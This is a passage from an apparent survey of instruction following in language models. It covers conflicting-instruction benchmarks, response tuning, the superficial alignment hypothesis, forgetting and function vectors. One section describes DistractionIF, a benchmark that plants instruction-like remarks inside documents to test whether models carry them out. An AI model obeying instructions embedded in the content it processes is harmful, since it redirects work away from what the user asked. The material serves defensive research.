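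Some instructions in *KCIF* do not apply to the question they come with. For example, a model told to add one to the answer only if it is a number should just print "copper" when the answer is "copper". Such instructions lowered scores by 5 to 20% compared with a plain request for the answer's text. A model that ignored the extra instruction would have scored the same, so the instruction affected the models' responses even though it did not apply.

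### Asking Qwen3.5 for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with the same questions under two instructions:

| Task | Usual instruction | Conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
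| Sentiment classification | Give the sentiment | Give the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic word problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

Each task had three datasets, and each instruction had three wordings. In both conditions, Farajidizaji and Raina checked whether the model gave the original correct answer. Under the conflicting instruction this is a failure, but simply counting such failures would flatter weak models, because a model that cannot solve a problem will rarely give its correct answer under any instruction. Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) therefore includes only the items that the model got right under the usual instruction:

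IFFR = P(ŷ_ns = y | ŷ_s = y) = |{ŷ_s = y} ∩ {ŷ_ns = y}| / |{ŷ_s = y}|

Here y is the original correct answer, ŷ_s is the model's answer under the usual (standard) instruction, and ŷ_ns is its answer under the conflicting (non-standard) one. The vertical bars around a set mean the number of items in it. Ten invented multiple-choice items show how the rate works:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
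|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | B | A |
| Asked for the correct option | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | A | C |
| Asked for an incorrect option | B | D | A | C | A | B | A | D | B | D |

The model gets items 1 to 8 right when asked for the correct option. When asked for an incorrect option, it still gives the correct one on six of those eight, so the IFFR is 6/8, or 75%. The rate excludes item 9, where the model also gives the correct option, B, when asked for an incorrect one. It had chosen A when asked for the correct option, so it may have chosen B in an attempt to answer incorrectly.

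These are the rates for the nine datasets, as percentages averaged over the three wordings:

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
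| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, a set of English exam questions for middle-school students, the rate fell from 95.72% for the smallest model to 4.15% for the largest. Random guessing among the four options would give a rate of about 25%, so neither figure could come from confusion. The smallest model almost always gave the answer it was told to avoid. The largest avoided that answer so reliably that it must have worked out which option was correct and then used the instruction to choose another. Accuracy under the usual instruction rose much less, from 70.15%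 to 95.01%.

The improvement with size was uneven. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 0.8-billion one. On film reviews and financial news, the failure rate rose from the 4-billion model to the 9-billion one. The 9-billion model's 57.29% on financial news is an average over three wordings with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the model must have largely followed one wording and largely ignored another.

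### What the failure rate misses

For arithmetic, a low failure rate does not prove that a model doubled the answer. If the answer is 12, the model should give 24, but 17 also counts as compliance. The 2-billion-parameter model's failure rate was about 24% on MAWPS, far lower than its 98% on reading comprehension, but it solved only about 40% of the MAWPS problems under the usual instruction. The extra step may often have led it to an unrelated number. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the smallest models' failure rates as approaching 100% in general, which does not hold for arithmetic. The share of correctly doubled answers would be a better measure.

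The main exception to the downward trend is the largest model's result on MultiArith. This 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.04% of the problems under the usual instruction. When told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled answer on 17.73% of the problems it could solve, up from 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Farajidizaji and Raina take this as a sign that the larger model sometimes reverted to the familiar task. But the two rates cover different problems, because each includes only those that the model could solve. Of MultiArith's 180 problems, the larger model solved about 34 more than the smaller one, and it gave the undoubled answer on about 24 more. Problems that the smaller model could not solve might therefore account for the whole increase. Comparing the models on the problems that both solved would settle this.

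Another limitation is that Farajidizaji and Raina tested the models without having them reason in writing first. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they took whichever permitted answer the model scored highest as its first token. In one prompt, they told the model to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite, but it had to do both before producing a single token. On arithmetic, the model wrote a response, but they asked for only the final answer. They switched off its thinking mode for all three tasks. The rates therefore describe models that answer immediately, and the small models might do better if they could first write down the ordinary answer.

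As in T0's evaluation, only the permitted answers could count, so the method also hid any refusal or question about what the user meant.

### Habits from fine-tuning

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked for conflicts beyond right and wrong answers. They studied the conventions in common fine-tuning data, such as clear lists and well-commented code, and wrote instructions that go against them. Their benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, of eight types:

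| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice question with no correct option |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Answer in three sentences with one, two and three typing errors |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command without explaining it |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
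| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Two people run along a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Ask several questions, withdraw them, and ask how many sides a triangle has |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Name the author of a novel according to a text that gives the wrong one |

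Language models judged the answers, and after some tuning their verdicts agreed with those of human experts 98% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its high setting, had the best score on the English questions, 75.66. o3-mini scored 74.67 and GPT-5 scored 73.72. All the models date from 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 perform.

Models that reason in writing before they answer generally did better than plain ones. The plain version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters came fifth on IFEval, an older test of requirements that a short program can check, but only fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Its reasoning version did better overall, but worse on three of the eight types. The table shows those three and the three largest gains, on the English questions:

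| Qwen3-235B | Plain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 40.28 | 54.22 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 21.86 | 58.42 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 21.72 | 57.91 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 35.66 | 56.59 |
| Code without comments | 85.37 | 79.67 |
| Instructional induction | 46.75 | 40.26 |
| Question correction | 34.81 | 5.93 |

The large loss on question correction is weak evidence about instruction following, because those questions contain no unusual instruction. The model should point out that none of the options is right. In one example, Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams. If anything, it followed the implied request to pick an option too closely.

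The two versions of Qwen3 may differ in how they were trained as well as in reasoning. A cleaner comparison used a single model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, which did better with reasoning switched on than off.

*Inverse IFEval* also scored models on the best of 32 attempts, and four of five scored close to 90 or higher. They could usually produce the required response, but often not on the first attempt. This fits the view that fine-tuning makes the conventional response more likely without removing the ability to give another. With so many attempts, however, some successes will be luck, especially when a task only requires a certain number of errors.

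### Refusal as a competing explanation

A model asked for a wrong answer may also give the correct one because its developers trained it not to state falsehoods. Such a model might identify what the user wants and then decline to do it. A test that checks only whether the answer is wrong would not distinguish this model from one whose answer was unaffected by the instruction.

The problem is most serious when models are asked for deliberately incorrect answers. On the English questions of this type in *Inverse IFEval*, o3-mini scored 93.91 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. The scores don't show whether DeepSeek-V3.1 followed a habit or a trained policy. The text of a response can help, since a refusal based on a trained policy often includes an explanation. In one published case, the Doubao model was given five easy questions and told that it "can only answer 1 correctly". It answered all five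 correctly without objecting, which looks more like habit, but the wording could also be taken as a remark about how hard the questions are.

Comparing types of instruction gives better evidence. Leaving out paragraph breaks involves no falsehood, so training in honesty cannot explain failures there. Claude 4 Opus scored 90.32 when asked for deliberately incorrect answers but 47.47 when asked for unconventional formatting. The open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, with 32.62 on incorrect answers and 71.72 on formatting. Training against false statements would produce this second pattern, but so would a strong, unintended habit of accuracy.

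Trained refusal is also an unlikely explanation for the small Qwen3.5 models. Farajidizaji and Raina say that all five sizes were post-trained with the same recipe. If that recipe had trained them to refuse requests for wrong answers, the largest should have refused too, but it chose an incorrect option almost every time. A policy of refusing such requests also wouldn't apply to most of the operations in *KCIF*, such as printing an answer in capitals.

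### Instructions inside the input

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents *DistractionIF*, a benchmark in which following the extra instruction is always wrong, whereas in the cases so far it was usually right. Each item has one main instruction, such as to translate or polish a text, and the text contains three remarks that resemble instructions. The remarks are like leftovers in real documents, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or the phrase "Output as JSON". The model should translate or polish them with the rest of the text, not carry them out.

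The main instruction comes in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. A model passes an item only if it does the main task, resists each of the three remarks and uses the right format. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments by hand for each of several models.

Without written reasoning, larger Qwen3 models scored lower in all three arrangements. The 0.6-billion-parameter model passed 65.97% of the items, while the 235-billion-parameter model passed 37.6%. Each pass also required completing the main task, so the smallest model could not have succeeded by ignoring everything.

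To look for a cause, Su and colleagues measured how likely the models found good and bad responses to the same prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when a model finds a text likely. They divided the perplexity of a response that had given in to the remarks by that of a correct one:

RMR = PPL_bad / PPL_gold

The Robustness Margin Ratio compares the per-token likelihoods that a model assigns to the correct response and the other response. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally likely. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model. All the models assigned a higher likelihood to the correct response, but the difference shrank as model size increased.

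This is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because the bad responses came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. A large Qwen3 model may assign high probability to another Qwen3 model's responses because the style is similar, however those responses handle the remarks. The test also used only items on which the largest model had failed completely. A fairer comparison would use good and bad responses from the same model.

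Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 new items, rewarding it for the share of the five criteria it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text were in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, but by only 2.9 points when they were in separate messages. Its IFEval score rose from 82.07 to 82.99, so it had not learned to resist instructions in general. The ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The trained model still had a far smaller ratio than the smallest Qwen3 model but a higher average pass rate, so the ratio alone does not determine how well a model resists distraction.

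### Why size helps in one test and hurts in the other

The results for Qwen3.5 and *DistractionIF* seem to contradict each other, because larger models were better at following an unusual instruction but worse at ignoring one. A difference between model families doesn't explain this, since both trends occur within Qwen3. On the English questions of *Inverse IFEval*, the plain 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 10 points higher than the 30-billion one. In *DistractionIF*, the 235-billion version was the worst Qwen3 model when the instruction and the text were in one message.

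The results are consistent with each other if larger models respond more strongly to instructions wherever they occur in a prompt. A stronger response improves the score when a user asks for an incorrect option, but lowers it when a document contains a stray instruction to output JSON. The main tasks in *DistractionIF* are also familiar, so a small model that falls back on the usual task will often do what the user wants, but it will fail when the user asks for the opposite sentiment.

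On this account, following an instruction and recognising whether it comes from the user are separate abilities, and larger models are not automatically better at recognising the source. The reinforcement learning result supports this, because Qwen3-8B got better at recognising the source without getting worse at following ordinary instructions. A direct test would put the same sentence, such as a request for JSON, in the user's message for half of the items and in the document for the rest. A model with both abilities would produce JSON only when the request was in the user's message.

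Written reasoning also had mixed effects. In *DistractionIF*, it lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token, but raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs. Su and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of this design from that of size, because Qwen3 has no equally large dense models. But total size alone does not explain the difference, since one of the models that improved has only 30 billion parameters.

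The benefit of reasoning is easier to understand when the user's own request conflicts with the usual task. To give twice the answer or the opposite label, a model first has to find the ordinary answer, and reasoning lets it write that answer down before changing it. This would explain why reasoning helped GPT-4 a lot with swapped labels on inference but little on sentiment, where the ordinary answer is easy to find. Ignoring a stray remark in a document requires no such step, and reasoning about the document may even give the model another chance to treat the remark as a request.

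## What the model can already do before instruction tuning

The tests with swapped labels and stray remarks show how far finished models use instructions, but not when in training they learned to. A widely held view is that they learned this during pretraining. Web text contains many questions followed by answers, so a base model may already connect an instruction with a suitable response. Fine-tuning may only make the model produce that response instead of some other continuation.

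Zhou, Liu and colleagues supported this view in 2023 with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with responses that was enough to turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. LIMA draws on Stack Exchange, wikiHow, Reddit and Super-NaturalInstructions, along with examples that Zhou's group wrote by hand (An, Kim and Kim, 2024, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*). The group claimed that knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches the model which formats to use with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). This claim is now called the superficial alignment hypothesis, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes it as a dominant perspective.

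### Training on responses alone

LIMA pairs each response with its instruction, so tuning on it could still teach the link between them. Hewitt and his co-workers removed that possibility with response tuning. They replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained the model to produce the responses:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | empty string)

This loss can teach a model what responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post, Hewitt recalls that he was studying how the quality of instructions affects tuning, and ran this extreme case only to confirm that the model would produce nonsense.

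The group tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's 1,030 training examples, once with the instructions and once without. They then gave both versions ordinary requests from a test set called AlpacaEval. For each request, a judge model compared the two responses and picked the better one, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. These are the win rates against the instruction-tuned version:

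| Base model | Untuned | Response-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

The figures are averages over five training runs, and the response-tuned rates have standard deviations below two points. The shortfall of six to seven points from parity (50%) is therefore too large to be explained by variation between runs, so training with the instructions does help. But training without them can still close most of the gap between 2.4% and parity.

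The responses might have contained hints about their instructions. GPT-4 flagged 99 of the 1,030 responses as beginning with a restatement of the request. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time, though results varied more between runs. The tags marking the user's and the assistant's turns might also have helped, because their names suggest a conversation. With meaningless letters in the tags, Llama's win rate was 41.8%.

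These win rates show that the responses depended on the instruction. The models always output the most probable next token, so a model that ignored the instruction would have given the same response to every request.

### Ranking responses before tuning

A base model could already link instructions to responses and still fail to answer, if it finds some other kind of text more probable than any response. To check this, Hewitt's group used a response-ranking test. They took two instructions with their responses and asked whether

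p(y | I) > p(y′ | I)

where y is the response to instruction I, and y′ is the response to the other instruction. A model that ignored I would pass half the time. On pairs from Alpaca's training data, the base Llama model passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The rates for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning with instructions therefore did not improve the ranking.

An invented example shows why a good ranking could be enough. Suppose a base model reads a request for a tiramisu recipe and assigns a probability of 0.95 to another request, 0.049 to the recipe and 0.001 to the rules of kickball, so it will most likely continue with another request. Now suppose that tuning makes every text that looks like a response 100 times more probable, whatever the instruction. After rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, the recipe has 0.82, another request 0.16 and the kickball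 rules 0.02. The model will now most likely give the recipe, although the tuning contained nothing about tiramisu.

The ranking test is fairly easy in one respect, because the two responses are usually about different things. A model could pass by matching topics, without distinguishing a summary of a text from a translation of it. A harder version would use one text with two instructions and compare the two responses. The test is too strict in another respect, because the probability of a whole response tends to fall with its length, so a short wrong response can rank above a long right one.

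### Human raters, separate requirements and refusals

An and colleagues tried response tuning independently, on four newer base models. Three undergraduates rated the responses to 805 AlpacaEval requests. The group also used InFoBench, whose 500 instructions break down into separate requirements, and measured the share of requirements met. The tuned models in this table learned from Alpaca's responses, either alone or with their instructions:

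| Base model | Unacceptable: untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Requirements met: untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 2% | 1% | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 5% | 1% | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 5% | 1% | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 13% | 8% | 21% | 60% | 68% |

Under their guidelines, raters could accept a response that missed minor requirements, so the ratings can hide lapses that InFoBench counts. One instruction asks for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned model got both details right. Pretraining evidently gives a model enough to answer most requests sensibly, while training with instructions improves how it handles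 details.

An experiment with refusals gives better evidence that response-tuned models use the meaning of a request. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 of Alpaca's ordinary responses, again without any requests, so nothing in the data showed when to refuse. Gemma-2-9B then refused 88% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% without the added refusals and 92% when the training data included the requests. It also refused 32% of harmless requests worded like unsafe ones, so alarming words alone did not always cause a refusal. But Mistral refused only 49% of unsafe requests after response tuning, compared with 89% after instruction tuning.

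Tuning on texts that were not responses also improved the model's answers. When the group tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts, GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers 3.24 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the model tuned on LIMA's responses. However, the excerpts were not ordinary news prose, because GPT-4o had first rewritten them in the tone of a friendly assistant.

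Base models also did well with no tuning when the prompt contained a few sample responses without the requests they answered. However, the prompt began by explaining where the user's query and the assistant's answer would appear.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning on LIMA still shows a model what good answers to many requests look like. Hewitt's group next tuned models on data where the responses have the wrong form for most requests. They used five narrow datasets, this time with the inputs included, and again measured the win rate against a model tuned on LIMA:

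| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code, given short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes, given the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, given the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

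(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, which is the mathematics figure in its table of results.)

A model tuned only on poems did not answer everything with a poem. When the group asked how the US states got their names, separate models tuned on poems, recipes, code and mathematics all gave some explanation, though not always an accurate one. The chess-tuned model replied with the moves of a game, as it did to almost every request.

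The group suspects that chess failed because games begin in very few ways. If nearly every training response starts with the same moves, a model can learn to produce them whatever the prompt, and little besides chess is likely to follow "1. e4". The recipes partly support this explanation. They all begin with a hyphen, and the recipe-tuned model also started its answer about the states with one. But many kinds of text can follow a hyphen, and the model went on to answer the question. The same explanation would fit the mT5 model that answered translation requests with "True" or "False", since those were the only responses in its training data.

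### Three rules written by hand

If such different kinds of tuning lead to instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. Earlier work by Lin and colleagues had found that 77.7% of the tokens in a good response are ones that the base model would have chosen anyway. That alone does not make the change simple, because it may be hard to know which of the remaining tokens to change, and to what. Hewitt's group therefore tried to write the change down as a short program. It gives each possible next token w a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and multiplies them by those of the base model:

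p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) × p_rules(w | text so far) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding s to a token's score multiplies its probability by eˢ before this rescaling. The program has three rules:

- Raise the score of the token that ends the response, from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens.
- Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example −5 for "I" and +1 for the marks that begin a list.
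- Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token already used.

The first rule counters base models' tendency to go on too long. The second discourages them from repeating the prompt's formatting or declining to answer, and the third discourages them from writing variations on their first sentence. A score of −1.5 cuts a token's relative probability to about 22% of what it was, and −5 cuts it to less than 1%.

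With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned version. It won 10.4% without the ending rule, 16.3% without the fixed changes and 14.3% without the repetition penalty. None of the rules contains information about which response suits which instruction, so that link must come from the base model. In the published code, the repetition penalty also covers the words of the instruction, which would if anything make it harder to stay on the subject.

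A win rate of 24.4% means that the judge preferred the model's answer that often, not that the model followed 24.4% of its instructions. Of three sample responses in the paper, only an explanation of kickball answers the question well. Asked how the US states got their names, the model described the country's size, population and early settlers, which is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Hewitt also doubts that single-task tuning teaches models these particular rules. The program proves only that a simple change can be enough.

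### Instructions in the pretraining data

A base model's pretraining data may already contain many instructions. A Stack Exchange thread is a question with answers, and developers increasingly add instruction data on purpose. Meta has not published Llama 2's training data, so outsiders cannot check it for instructions. This is why Hewitt's group also tested OLMo, whose developers say they did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data. Response-tuned OLMo did about as well against its instruction-tuned version as response-tuned Llama 2 did against its own. In a similar test by An and colleagues, response-tuned OLMo won 37% of the time.

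The OLMo results make it unlikely that the effect depends on instruction data that developers added deliberately. They don't rule out a role for questions and answers that occur naturally on the web, and the hypothesis requires some data of that kind. An and colleagues also argue that their other base models cannot have been trained on much data in the chat format, because those models rarely gave a valid response before tuning. This is weaker evidence, since the models may have been trained on instructions in another format.

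In some newer models, pretraining and instruction tuning may no longer be distinct stages. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes how to turn pretraining documents into billions of instructions with answers, using about 18 million templates based on real users' queries. Models pretrained from scratch on only these pairs did better on tests of free-form answers than models trained on the same number of tokens in the usual way. If response tuning worked on such a model, that would reveal little about what a model learns from ordinary text prediction.

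### How much tuning adds

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning than LIMA's thousand examples. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure it by the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T when it has access to the model's weights θ:

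C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P, θ) ≥ δ }

They interpret the hypothesis to mean that, with access to the model, short programs can perform many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of additional parameters. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so they searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on that length.

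On school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, while none of the base models in the study scored above 29.6% without help. Instruction following took more, with the base version of Olmo 3 7B needing about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. That is far less than the terabytes of pretraining data, but far more than a few hand-written rules. A network with random weights reached 26.6% with the same methods, so a model can meet some of the test's requirements, such as avoiding commas, without any pretraining.

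After the developers' own post-training, anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the scores. This fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But post-training also raised the best IFEval score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 49.6% to 70.5%. Either post-training added some ability, or the search failed to bring out everything the base model could do. Both models' post-training data included examples made for IFEval, which complicates the comparison.

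Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They call knowledge superficial only if shallow changes to the final choice of tokens can reproduce it. By that measure, superficial knowledge makes up a significant part of alignment, particularly for safety, but not all of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, so when this method fails on a task, that doesn't prove the base model lacked the ability.

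A test of entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are as they move during a story, supports the hypothesis more directly. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2. Tuning raised scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve scores on an implicit test of the same ability, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The gains on open-ended questions therefore don't show that tuning taught the models to follow a story.

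### What this means for shortcuts

According to the bound derived earlier, training cannot reward a model for using instructions that do not help predict the response. Response tuning is the limiting case, because the model never sees an instruction during tuning and so gets no reward for using one. Yet the tuned models do use instructions. We therefore cannot conclude that a model will rely on a shortcut just because its training data does not reward instruction use. Similarly, a model that learns almost as well from simplified definitions may still be able to use full ones. This holds even if the pretraining data was full of instructions, since the fine-tuning data still gave no reward for using them.

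But fine-tuning can also weaken an ability from pretraining. The language agents' training data always included the task description, but the history usually predicted the next action without it, and fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to the task. Response tuning gives the model no instructions that it could learn to disregard. The poetry data is more like the agents' data, because every prompt asks for a poem and that part of the request adds no information. However, the poetry-tuned models still answered other requests.

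One difference is that the tests after poetry tuning used requests nothing like the training prompts, such as asking for a recipe, whereas the agents received new tasks in the same households and shops as in training. A model may rely on a shortcut when prompts resemble its training data and otherwise behave more or less like the base model.

### Fine-tuning as a change in the inferred task

This pattern suggests that fine-tuning may change which task a model infers from a prompt rather than what it is able to do. The idea can be written as a sum over possible tasks t:

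p(y | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) × p(y | t, prompt)

The first factor is the weight the model assigns to task t given the prompt, and the second is how likely it is to produce y when doing that task. Tuning on mathematics problems could raise the weight of "solve a mathematics problem" and leave the second factor unchanged for every other task. The model would then seem to have forgotten how to do other tasks, when it had only stopped inferring them from the prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) includes conjugate prompting, a method based on this idea that tries to reduce forgetting by counteracting changes in implicit task inference.

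If the account is right, tuning should have the greatest effect on prompts that resemble the tuning data. Hewitt's group found this in a model tuned on mathematics problems. They measured how similar each of LIMA's instructions was to those problems, and whether the model's response looked more like a mathematics solution or a LIMA response. The model wrote in the style and notation of the solutions when the instructions were most similar to the problems, but gave ordinary answers to most of the others.

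Many of the ordinary answers did, however, end with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the mathematics data marks its final results. Correctly inferring that a prompt asks for a recipe would not explain the added number, so the tuning had also created a habit that carried over to other tasks. The greater effect on similar prompts may also have a simpler explanation, because training a neural network on some inputs generally changes its output most for inputs like them. One could test between the explanations by rewording a request that the tuned model now handles badly so that it looks less like the tuning data. If the answer became good again, that would show the model had kept the ability.

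Many studies of forgetting can't settle this, because they measure only how much worse a model gets. *Forget About It* (2025) reports that T0 models fine-tuned on one task after another lost much of what they had learned on the first task. After 2,000 steps, the loss on that task for the 3- or 11-billion-parameter models was of the same order as for a model trained on every task except that one.

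 The high loss could mean that the skill was gone, or that the models no longer recognised the task.

*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random labels for one task and then tested them on others. How much performance fell depended mainly on the test task, not the training task, and performance on many tasks fell more after training on another task's random labels than after training on their own. If the training had erased knowledge of a particular task, performance on that task should have fallen most. A general tendency to answer at random fits the results better, though it does not explain why performance fell less on common-sense tests than on others.

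Forgetting can also happen without any confusion about the task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified classification problem in which a model starts with perfect accuracy on an earlier task and then learns a new one from a teacher's correct answers. If the teacher prefers one style more strongly for one class of answers than for the other, and the new prompts are not centred on zero, supervised fine-tuning provably lowers accuracy on the earlier task. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model's own responses, keeps that accuracy perfect. The supervised model loses accuracy because it learns a connection between style and meaning that holds only in the new data.

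## How instructions are represented inside the model

The idea that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers assumes that inferring the task and carrying it out are separate steps. Scores alone cannot confirm this, because two models can compute the same answer in different ways. Researchers therefore measure a model's intermediate computations, then change them and see whether the answer changes too.

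### Activations and attention heads

These models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its vectors contain 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to every token's vector, and part of what it adds comes from the attention heads. The vectors' values for a particular prompt are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute the probabilities of the next token. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so if the answer depends on the instruction, they must have carried information from the instruction's tokens to the final token.

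### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that carry information about the task. They used demonstrations of simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities, and extracted a vector for each task in four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct demonstrations and save each head's average output at the last token.
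2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that they no longer show the task, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, replace one head's output with its saved average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effects across all tasks and add up their saved averages for the task in question.

The sum is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, it combines only 10 of the 448 heads.

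To test the vectors, Todd and co-workers added them to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only the words that the model handled correctly when it had ten proper demonstrations:

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
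| New word, shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, often overriding the wording of the prompt. When GPT-J continued "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", it gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

A vector might only make certain kinds of words more likely, which would be an internal version of guessing from the answer format. To check, Todd's group converted the vectors directly into word probabilities. The vector for capitals favoured words like "Moscow" and "Bangkok", and the one for the past tense favoured past-tense verbs. The group then built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words. The substitute for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, but the substitute for antonyms reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.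 Favouring certain words therefore explains part of the vectors' effect, and a large part for capitals, but not all of it.

### Vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions, using 50 of the same tasks. They showed demonstrations to a large Llama model and had it write candidate instructions, then kept the five that worked best for each task and model. The candidates for antonyms included "Reverse the semantic meaning" as well as instructions that used the word "antonym". They replaced the shuffled demonstrations with text that revealed nothing about the task (strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks) and averaged the results.

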